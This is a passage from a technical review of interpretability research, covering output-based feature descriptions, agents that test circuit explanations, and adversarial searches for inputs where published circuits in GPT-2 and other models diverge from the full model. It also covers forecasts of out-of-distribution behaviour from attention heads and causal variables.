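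The guesses were riskier than ordinary descriptions because the researchers could not adjust them to fit the text. First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so the active ones can reveal much of a hidden passage. In six of the studies, including those on features 1447 and 479, the researchers therefore also avoided using the first layer's activations. They checked their guesses mainly against the strongest activations, and did not compare them with the guesses of someone who lacked the circuit. The paper gives the number of studies as nine in one place and eight in another, and either is too few for a reliable success rate.

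### Describing a feature by what it does to the output

The text that activates a feature may be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. Together, the two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

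They described the effect in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into logits, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The second strengthens the feature while the model reads random text, then lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns each list into a description. The researchers used two tests to compare these descriptions with ordinary ones.

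- **Input test:** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
- **Output test:** The model being studied continues openings such as "I think" while the researchers hold the feature at a high value. They repeat this with two random features, and a judge picks the set of texts that best matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

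Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, while those based on effects on the model's output did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating text passed the input test about 86% of the time, compared with 71 to 74% for those based on output effects. The input test is lenient, because an uninformative description could pass up to half the time and even a tiny difference in average activation counts as a pass.

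Combining the two kinds of description gave the best results overall. On the output test, the best scores were about 66% for residual-stream features and 45 to 50% for MLP features. By the skill score, the descriptions removed about half of the errors expected from guessing for the residual stream, and a quarter or less for the MLP layers. The output test measures predictions about interventions, because the researchers forced the feature to be active.

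Paulo and colleagues also found features that were easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activated them. One made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. Among the features they tested, those with higher fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower scores for descriptions of their effects. A low score on activating text may therefore mean only that the feature is better described by its effect.

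### From a description to a prompt

Pasting a baseball into a picture tests the whole route from a visual feature to a label. The equivalent for a language model would be to write a prompt intended to activate a feature and predict how the output will change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did the first part, writing prompts to activate "dead" features, which had not been active on any text in a large dataset. Descriptions based on these features' effects, if they are right, may suggest text that activates them.

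The researchers tested 1,850 dead features in Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each feature, they produced 150 sentences from the descriptions and 1,450 sequences from the lists of affected tokens. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% in the MLP layers.

These figures overstate how well the descriptions predict activations, because each feature had 1,600 chances and one success was enough. Sentences written from the verbal descriptions accounted for only 70 of the 576 successes, while 423 came from a single listed token after the marker that opens a text. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how many successes required the lists.

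The experiment also did not measure whether the prompts changed the model's output as the descriptions implied. Activating a feature may not be enough to produce that change, because an ordinary prompt activates the feature less strongly than an experimenter can by setting its value directly, and also activates other features. If 60% of a writer's prompts activate a feature, and the expected change follows in half of those cases, the full prediction is right for only 30% of the prompts.

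Mu and Andreas tested the full path from description to model output for one example, the "nobody" neuron in their sentence classifier. A systematic test would need a random sample of features, matched control prompts that leave each feature inactive, and a prediction of which words each feature should make more likely.

### Agents that test their own explanations

Bills and colleagues automated part of the search for errors in neuron descriptions. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a description, then revised it using the neuron's activations on them. They reported that this improved the scores. The revised description then needs a test on text that wasn't used in the revision.

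More recent systems use agents, which are language models that plan experiments, run code and decide what to do next. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HYVE, for "hypothesize, validate, explain". Several other agents describe single neurons or features, but HYVE receives a known circuit and has to explain each of its components.

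1. **Observe.** The agent writes code to inspect a component's activations or attention on example inputs.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes what the component does.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, states which result would support or refute the hypothesis, and runs the experiment.
4. **Revise or accept.** If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three.

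To score the explanations, the researchers created AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 semi-synthetic circuits with 163 annotated components. Each circuit starts as a compiled program, like the synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, but further training makes its weights look more like those of an ordinary model. The program specifies what each component should do. Two language models graded the explanations, and the researchers used the lower grade.

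| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Identified the circuit's task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because there were only five types, and 72 of the 163 components belonged to one of them. An agent that always chose that type would be right 44% of the time.

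The agent can identify the task without understanding the circuit, because it also sees examples of inputs and outputs. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model. Both identified the task equally often, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. HYVE did better on the individual components, where behaviour alone is less informative.

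Khan and colleagues regard validation as the main obstacle because the agents usually began with reasonable hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini scored an average of 1.94 out of 2 for how well the observations supported them. The plans for testing those hypotheses scored 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.24 for Claude and 1.41 for Gemini. Almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments were more likely to leave part of the hypothesis untested.

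In one case, an agent proposed that a component that detects words common in spam combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to test this by altering the component's activation on spam words and checking whether performance fell. A fall would show that the component matters, but it would also occur if the component only recognised the current word. The agent could have distinguished the two explanations by changing the earlier tokens and keeping the current one the same.

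Skipping validation lowered the share of tasks identified by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, and skipping the observations lowered it by 2 to 18. An agent can therefore often reach the right answer without a proper test, but only someone who already had the program could then tell its correct explanations from its mistaken ones.

Performance on these circuits was a poor guide to performance on an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues gave HYVE a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. Gemini often described a component as causing the answer because its activations were correlated with the answer, even when intervening on the component had little effect.

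## Searches for inputs where a published circuit and its model disagree

A circuit that has passed several experiments may still fail on untested inputs. Researchers can look for such inputs by running the circuit and the full model on many sentences and selecting those where the outputs differ most. This search looks for failures in the explanation rather than in the model, which may well be right on a sentence where the circuit fails.

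### A million pairs for each circuit

A search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, covered the IOI circuit and the circuits for two other tasks.

- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers together make later years more probable.
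- **Docstring:** A four-layer transformer without MLPs continues the documentation of a Python function. If the function's parameters are "order, match, fields, model, old, parent" and the text has already described "fields" and "model", the next name should be "old".

For each task, the researchers sampled 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs that lack the information needed for the answer. For example, IOI patch sentences have three different names, and greater-than patch sentences have a start year ending in 01. They then ran the circuit on all one million pairs, using the patch input for resample ablation of every connection outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, and looked at the high percentiles and the maximum as well as the mean.

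| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model gives nearly all its probability to one name, a divergence of 5.15 nats means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.6%.

In the worst IOI pair, the input was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". In the patch sentence, Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam go to the garden. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them", which would be a sensible ending for the patch sentence.

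Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggested that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active when the object is romantic. The ten pairs are weak evidence for this, because the other four involved basketballs and all four kisses came from the same sentence about Erica and Justin. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces at the highest percentiles, but it also did so on some other objects. A proper test would be to predict high divergences for new romantic objects, such as roses, and lower ones for spoons or umbrellas, and then measure them.

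Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same patch input, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit often predicted "file", although the original function had no such parameter. Some component outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence the answer, at least for certain patch inputs.

In the greater-than task, the circuit and the model diverged most on late start years, such as 1694, which the researchers say was predictable. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over all later years, while the patch input pulls the circuit towards an even spread over 02 to 99. For a start year of 1694, only five years qualify, so the divergence is ln(98/5), or about 3.0. For 1705, it is ln(98/94), or about 0.04. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

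### Matching the patch input to the sentence

These divergences are high partly because Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired every input with every patch input. The original tests of the circuits used more similar pairs. For IOI, the patch sentence had the same place and object as the input and differed only in the names. The researchers repeated the search with pairs matched this way.

| Circuit, matched pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
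|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

They argue that the mixed pairs are acceptable because the three-step account of IOI never mentions the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. But the account only covers how the model chooses between names, and a patch sentence with a different object may also disrupt the parts of the model that make it expect a name.

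Some of the mixed figures are also inconsistent with the outputs printed beside them. In one IOI pair with a divergence of 13.50, "Allison" is the top answer for both the model and the circuit. If the model were certain of "Allison", that divergence would require the circuit to give the name a probability of about 1 in 730,000. But the circuit's top answer, out of 50,257 possible tokens, must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. The matched IOI examples are consistent with their divergences, so the matched figures are more reliable.

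The matched pairs also make the failures easier to interpret. The IOI circuit does well on most of them but very badly on a few, and its largest error is 15 times the mean. In all ten bad cases the paper lists, the circuit's top answer is the giver's own name. Eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which supports the idea about romance. But all ten contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", which could equally be the cause.

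The listed cases for the greater-than task all have start years ending in 20 or 80. When the start year is 1520, the model's top predictions for the last two digits of the end year are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The circuit still predicts later years, but it apparently lacks whatever makes the model more likely to predict round numbers.

### How many inputs a worst-case claim needs

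Suppose someone wants to claim that the divergence is below a certain value on 99% of inputs. The 99th percentile of a sample may be lower than the true one by chance, so it is safer to use a slightly higher point in the sample, such as the 99.5th percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved that, for n independent inputs, this gives a valid upper bound with probability

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

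Here p is the percentile of interest (0.99), ε is the safety margin (0.005), the half-brackets mean rounding up, and F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. They calculated how many inputs this requires and compared the result with two simpler but more cautious formulas.

| Percentile | Margin | Confidence | Inputs needed (exact) | Chernoff bound | Hoeffding bound |
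|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |

With 1,049 inputs, the bound is the sixth-highest divergence in the sample. It falls below the true 99th percentile only if five or fewer inputs have divergences above that percentile. On average about ten would, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%.

The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs, so they are not independent samples. Counting them as 1,000 samples gives a confidence of about 93% for the same percentile and margin. The result also doesn't show how badly the circuit and model can disagree on the remaining 1% of inputs, or how they compare on inputs outside the templates. The IOI templates included only eight objects, and the researchers wonder what would happen with a different one, such as an atomic bomb.

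For small networks, a proof can rule out disagreements across a whole region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and a copy of its circuit so that both receive the same input. A program called a verifier then checks whether any input in the region could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Each region contains all slightly altered versions of a particular image, so it includes infinitely many inputs.

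They used this check while searching for circuits in four image networks, and removed a component only if the verifier could guarantee that the rest would still match the network. For comparison, they ran the same search checking only sampled images. Depending on the dataset, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling search matched the network throughout the region, compared with 100% of the verified circuits. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. Current verifiers can't handle large language models, and a guarantee about small changes to one image doesn't extend to a different image.

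### Three faults in an explanation

Once a search has found a disagreement, researchers have to work out what is wrong with the explanation. There are three main possibilities.

- **The circuit omits components.** Restoring the missing parts, while leaving everything else ablated, should bring back the model's answer.
- **The verbal algorithm is wrong.** The circuit may contain the right components, but they don't do what the description claims, so the description gives wrong forecasts about the full model.
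- **The stated scope was too wide.** The explanation holds for the inputs used to form it, but the model handles some of the other inputs differently.

An unsuitable patch input can also cause a disagreement even when the explanation is correct, so researchers should rule that out first. They then need more than one input on which the circuit and model disagree. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that two very different functions can agree at a single point. Adding the right components can increase the disagreement on one sentence while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall.

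### Errors that the circuit doesn't reproduce

The model's mistakes can help reveal components missing from a circuit, because a circuit can do a task well without the parts that sometimes cause the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits separately on inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong. GPT-2 small scored the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences.

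Under mean ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and three kinds of circuit from automatic searches agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 96% but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. On the rest, it chose the right name.

The model often has low confidence in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance could easily reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared these errors with correct answers of equally low confidence. The gap between the two remained for every IOI circuit but narrowed on several other tasks.

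A search for attention heads to restore to the hand-built circuit selected 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, restoring these raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other sentences fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%. This is strong evidence that the original circuit omits components that matter.

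The extended circuit still predicts the model's choices poorly. It disagrees with the model on about 332 of the 26,000 sentences, compared with about 363 for the original circuit. Always predicting the correct name would mispredict the model on only 225.

Some of the restored heads carry information about the object. For the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced the information these heads received about the object with information about "snack". This corrected 107 of the errors. When they also held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences which name the circuit suppresses, contrary to the assumption behind the mixed pairs. This could explain why romantic objects cause errors, but the researchers did not identify which property of the object matters.

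Automatic searches can miss components too. Makou and colleagues note that different combinations of search method and score find different incomplete sets of IOI heads.

### Sentences that repeat both names

When Wang and colleagues repeated both names, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong one on only 23% of sentences, although under the three-step account the model has no basis for choosing. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues investigated why the model does so well. They added one or two remarks such as "Mary was happy" before the clause about the gift, and tested the full model and the circuit on 200 sentences of each type.

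| Mentions of the recipient | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The researchers report that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. They probably calculated this figure from the average logit difference of 2.12 rather than by counting sentences, since 1 / (1 + e^−2.12) is 0.89. The same conversion gives 97% for ordinary sentences and 77% for sentences that mention the right name three times. In the last case, the researchers reasoned that the model should suppress the most frequent name, "Mary", which would make it prefer "John", but it still preferred "Mary".

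When run alone, the circuit errs in the other direction. Its preference for "Mary" hardly falls with two mentions, and with three it is more than twice the model's. The verbal algorithm and the circuit diagram are supposed to describe the same mechanism, but they lead to different predictions for these sentences, and neither prediction matches the model's behaviour.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers run it. The original circuit includes paths into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because only "John" occurred twice in the original sentences. Ablation cuts off all other paths, so the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and it always suppresses "John". The researchers call this S2 hacking, after S2, their label for the subject's second mention. One S-inhibition head attends about equally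 to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but mostly to "John" in the circuit.

A new search with the original method, meant to find out what the full model does, produced circuits with the same 26 heads as the old one. The circuit for two mentions added 10 connections to the original 110, and the circuit for three mentions added 20, so 92% and 85% of their connections came from the original. The new circuits' logit differences were 1.62 for two mentions and 0.97 for three. Both were below the model's, but with three mentions the new circuit was much closer to the model than the original circuit was.

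The original circuit therefore had the right heads but lacked some connections needed for the new sentences. The verbal algorithm has a more serious fault, because the model doesn't simply remove every repeated name. Two of the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model usually ranks "Mary" higher.

The order of the names also affects the model's logit difference. When both names occur twice, the difference is about 2.8 if "Mary" comes first and 1.2 if "John" does. The researchers found an early head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and suggest that it helps determine which name the model suppresses. A revised algorithm would have to include this effect. The effect also fits Franco and colleagues' finding that IOI circuits cluster by name order.

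### Answer letters in Chinchilla

An account can also fail because it describes a feature too generally. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They tried to explain only how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, not how it knows which answer is right.

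In their account, some heads first move information about the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then form a query for that answer's position in the list, such as third. The keys at the labels A, B, C and D mark each label's position, so a query for the third item matches C, and the heads copy that letter to the output. The researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance on ordinary questions.

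If those dimensions represent "Nth item in a list", they should work with other labels too. The researchers tested this by changing the prompts and patching the simplified attention from one prompt into another.

- Changing the punctuation between the options, or removing the introduction, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
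- With the numbers 1 to 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The random letters are the clearest evidence against the general account. Keys for the new letters pointed in roughly the same direction as before but were weaker, so the heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the identity of its label. Lieberum and colleagues also suggest that the model may have seen far more lists labelled A to D in training. The numbers are less informative because Chinchilla did badly with them.

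The account describes reasonably well how these heads handle A, B, C and D, but the claim that it applied to lists in general was too broad. The researchers expected the remaining details to matter for adversarial inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D, but did not test such inputs.

### When the model uses the greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues tested the scope of their circuit by changing the wording around the numbers. The circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices, and only 67.8% on a list of increasing years. Adding one more MLP layer and two more heads raised the result for lists to 90.3%. The circuit therefore omits components that the model needs for lists but not for the sentences from which the researchers derived it.

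The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. If a war ended in 1732 and the model has to fill in the year it started, the last two digits should be below 32, but GPT-2 small still predicts larger numbers. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. Someone who knew the circuit could have predicted both errors, because the described circuit raises the probability of years after the given year and has no part that checks whether the wording calls for an earlier one.

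The same reasoning would give the wrong prediction for "1732 is smaller than 17". The greater-than circuit could solve this, but the model relies on other heads and MLP layers and repeats "32". To predict the model's behaviour on new wordings, the explanation would also need to specify when the model uses the circuit.

A circuit's poor performance on a new wording doesn't always mean that the model has switched to another mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found on one variant of a task on the other variants, and warns that a drop may only mean that the new variant is harder for the model. Some circuits also did poorly on the variant used to find them. For one automatic search method, 17 of 59 faithfulness scores on that variant were below 0.3, including four at zero or lower. A test of scope should therefore start with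 a circuit that works on its original inputs, and compare its results with the full model's accuracy on each new wording.

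## Forecasts of out-of-distribution behaviour from model internals

Most of the tests so far made a few forecasts about one model, so a lucky choice of example could explain a good result. Other researchers make the same type of forecast for hundreds of models, or for thousands of inputs to one model, and score all the forecasts. They examine each model's internals on familiar data, then test the forecasts on a different kind of data.

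### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, on the balanced-bracket task. The training data excluded every string on which two rules disagree.

- **Counting rule:** accept the string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- **Nesting rule:** accept it if the numbers are equal and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

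The string "())(" separates the two rules.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network that just compares the totals accepts it. By the third position there are two closing brackets and one opening bracket, so a network that checks the nesting rejects it. Li and colleagues gave every network 1,000 strings of this kind and used the share it rejected to measure how closely it follows the nesting rule.

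Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but the networks differed on the new strings. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had one layer. Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the new strings, although only three rejected them all.

Another 18 networks, all with one layer, followed neither rule and instead accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have made them accept about half of the bad ones. A rule that has no visible effect on a network's answers to familiar inputs can therefore determine its answers to new ones.

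### Reading the rule from attention

To forecast each network's rule, the researchers looked at where its heads attend at the end of a familiar string. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention separates them from the other positions, for example by giving 70% to the third bracket and 10% to each of the others. The researchers classified heads as hierarchical if they did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, and nearly all were of two types.

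- **Violation-detecting heads** attend more to violations on every string.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend more to violations if the last position is a violation, and more to the other positions if it isn't.

A sign-matching head attends to the third and fourth brackets of "()))", which has more closing than opening brackets. On "())(((", which has more opening brackets, the same head attends to every bracket except the third.

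A network that only counts brackets does not need to locate violations, so the forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head, so the forecast missed about a third of them.

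Li and colleagues then scored forecasts about held-out networks using AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if 80% of nesting networks have the head and 10% of the others do, a forecaster that checks only for the head ranks 72% of pairs correctly and ties on 26%. Counting half of the ties as correct gives an AUROC of 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

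| Basis of the forecast | New networks, settings already seen | New networks, settings not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). When the forecaster had seen networks with the same settings, knowing the settings was more useful than examining the heads, partly because one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. The number of layers alone therefore classifies a third of the networks.

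In the last column, predictions from the training settings were almost bound to fail, because all 30 networks in each held-out group had the same number of layers and the same weight decay. They differed only in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. Predictions from the attention heads still distinguished between these networks, although they ranked many pairs wrongly.

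The five general statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, gave slightly better forecasts than the interpretation of the heads, even though they involve no idea of nesting. However, using them required a statistical model trained on networks whose rule was already known, whereas the forecast from the heads follows from a hypothesis about what the heads track.

Someone who suspects these two rules can also run the network on a few strings such as "())(". A forecast from internals would be more valuable if nobody knew which new inputs to try, but then it would be harder to know which attention patterns to look for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable structure is harder to find when researchers don't know the possible rules in advance.

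### Turning sentences into questions

The second experiment used 79 language models with the same architecture, differing essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each learned to turn statements into questions, such as changing "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" to "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?"

A model can turn a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules gave the same result in training, where the first auxiliary was always the main clause's. They give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

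The researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They forecast that models with such a head would follow the main-clause rule. These forecasts had an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out models.

The same forecast looks weaker when we measure its accuracy. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the rule, so forecasting that every model would follow it would be right 67% of the time. Basing the forecast on whether a model has the head raises this to about 72%, or four more models forecast correctly.

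The familiar sentences also can't show what the head detects. The main auxiliary always comes first in them, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would show the same pattern. Someone with only that pattern could just as well have forecast the first-auxiliary rule. This experiment therefore links the head to the rule more by observed correlation than by an understanding of the head.

### Removing the heads behind the forecast

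Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks use their hierarchical heads by replacing every head's attention pattern with equal attention to all earlier positions. If the heads carry out the nesting rule, the networks should then accept badly nested strings more often.

Networks with violation-detecting heads did accept more of them, but networks with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the change. Networks with this attention pattern were more likely to follow the rule, even though the pattern itself made them follow it less closely. Changing one head at a time gave the same result, as did substituting each head's average pattern.

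This reversal doesn't apply directly to the heads used for the original forecasts, because the researchers classified those heads on familiar strings but found the reversal by classifying heads on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. Removing either type of head, as classified on familiar strings, tended to weaken the nesting rule. Heads classified on the new strings were also associated with that rule, but nobody could use them for a forecast without first running the new strings.

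It is unclear why a network would keep a head that interferes with its rule. Sign-matching heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts, so Li and colleagues doubt these heads are leftovers from early training. They suggest the heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Removing the attention patterns had large effects on the new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects were weakly correlated across networks (0.24), perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere.

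In the question-forming models, removing the heads changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Those heads predicted the rule to some extent but neither supported nor suppressed it. The paper therefore presents the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general law.

### Forecasting which answers will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a single model would answer each prompt correctly. They used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and earlier research had described at least part of the mechanism for each task.

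- **IOI:** give the name that occurs only once.
- **PriceTag:** decide whether a price lies between two limits.
- **RAVEL:** name the country a city is in.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- **UnlearnHP:** obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, replacing common American names with the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese, reduced accuracy on IOI from 98% to 83%.

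Both new methods rely on a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the model supposedly computes to reach its answer. In IOI, the variable is whether the correct name came first or second. The researchers used interchange interventions on familiar prompts to find a small set of directions in the activations that carries this variable.

The first method, counterfactual simulation, repeats the intervention with a new prompt.

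1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations that carry the variable.
2. Copy them into a run on a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the answer is now the one that the explanation implies.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The more often the intervention works, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is to be right.

Suppose the new prompt mentions John and Mary, and John gives something away. The variable should be "second", because Mary is the second name. The experimenter copies it into a run on another prompt, in which Peter and Alice are at the library and Alice gives away a book. The original answer to that prompt is "Peter", but with the variable changed to "second", the model should answer "Alice". If it often doesn't, it probably didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt, and its answer to the new prompt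 may well be wrong.

The experimenter has to know which value to expect, and can infer it from either the new prompt or the model's answer. Someone who infers it from the prompt already knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's. A short program could do this for IOI and PriceTag, so high scores on those tasks are more useful as evidence about the mechanism than for catching errors.

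The second method, value probing, needs no interventions once the researchers have located the variable. They train a probe to read the variable's value and use the probe's confidence to forecast whether the model will answer correctly. If the probe gives "second" a probability of 97%, the model is probably right, while 55% suggests an error. But if the model clearly represents the wrong value, the probe will be confident and the forecast will be wrong.

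The researchers compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answer. The other is a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. For one change to each task, the table gives AUROC scores on familiar prompts and then on changed ones. For confidence and simulation, it shows the best version on each set of prompts.

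| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL, misleading examples | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
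| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the last-token probe did as well as simulation or better on several tasks, but its performance fell much more when the prompts changed. Simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Value probing was less reliable. It may have done poorly on RAVEL because the variable there has far more than two possible values, one for each country.

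In the RAVEL task, how well a confidence score performed could depend on the examples in the prompt. The prompt gave two example cities, both in the same country, then asked about a city in another country. When the examples were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and one version of the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90. When they were in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC to 0.69. Simulation had an AUROC of 0.93 in both cases.

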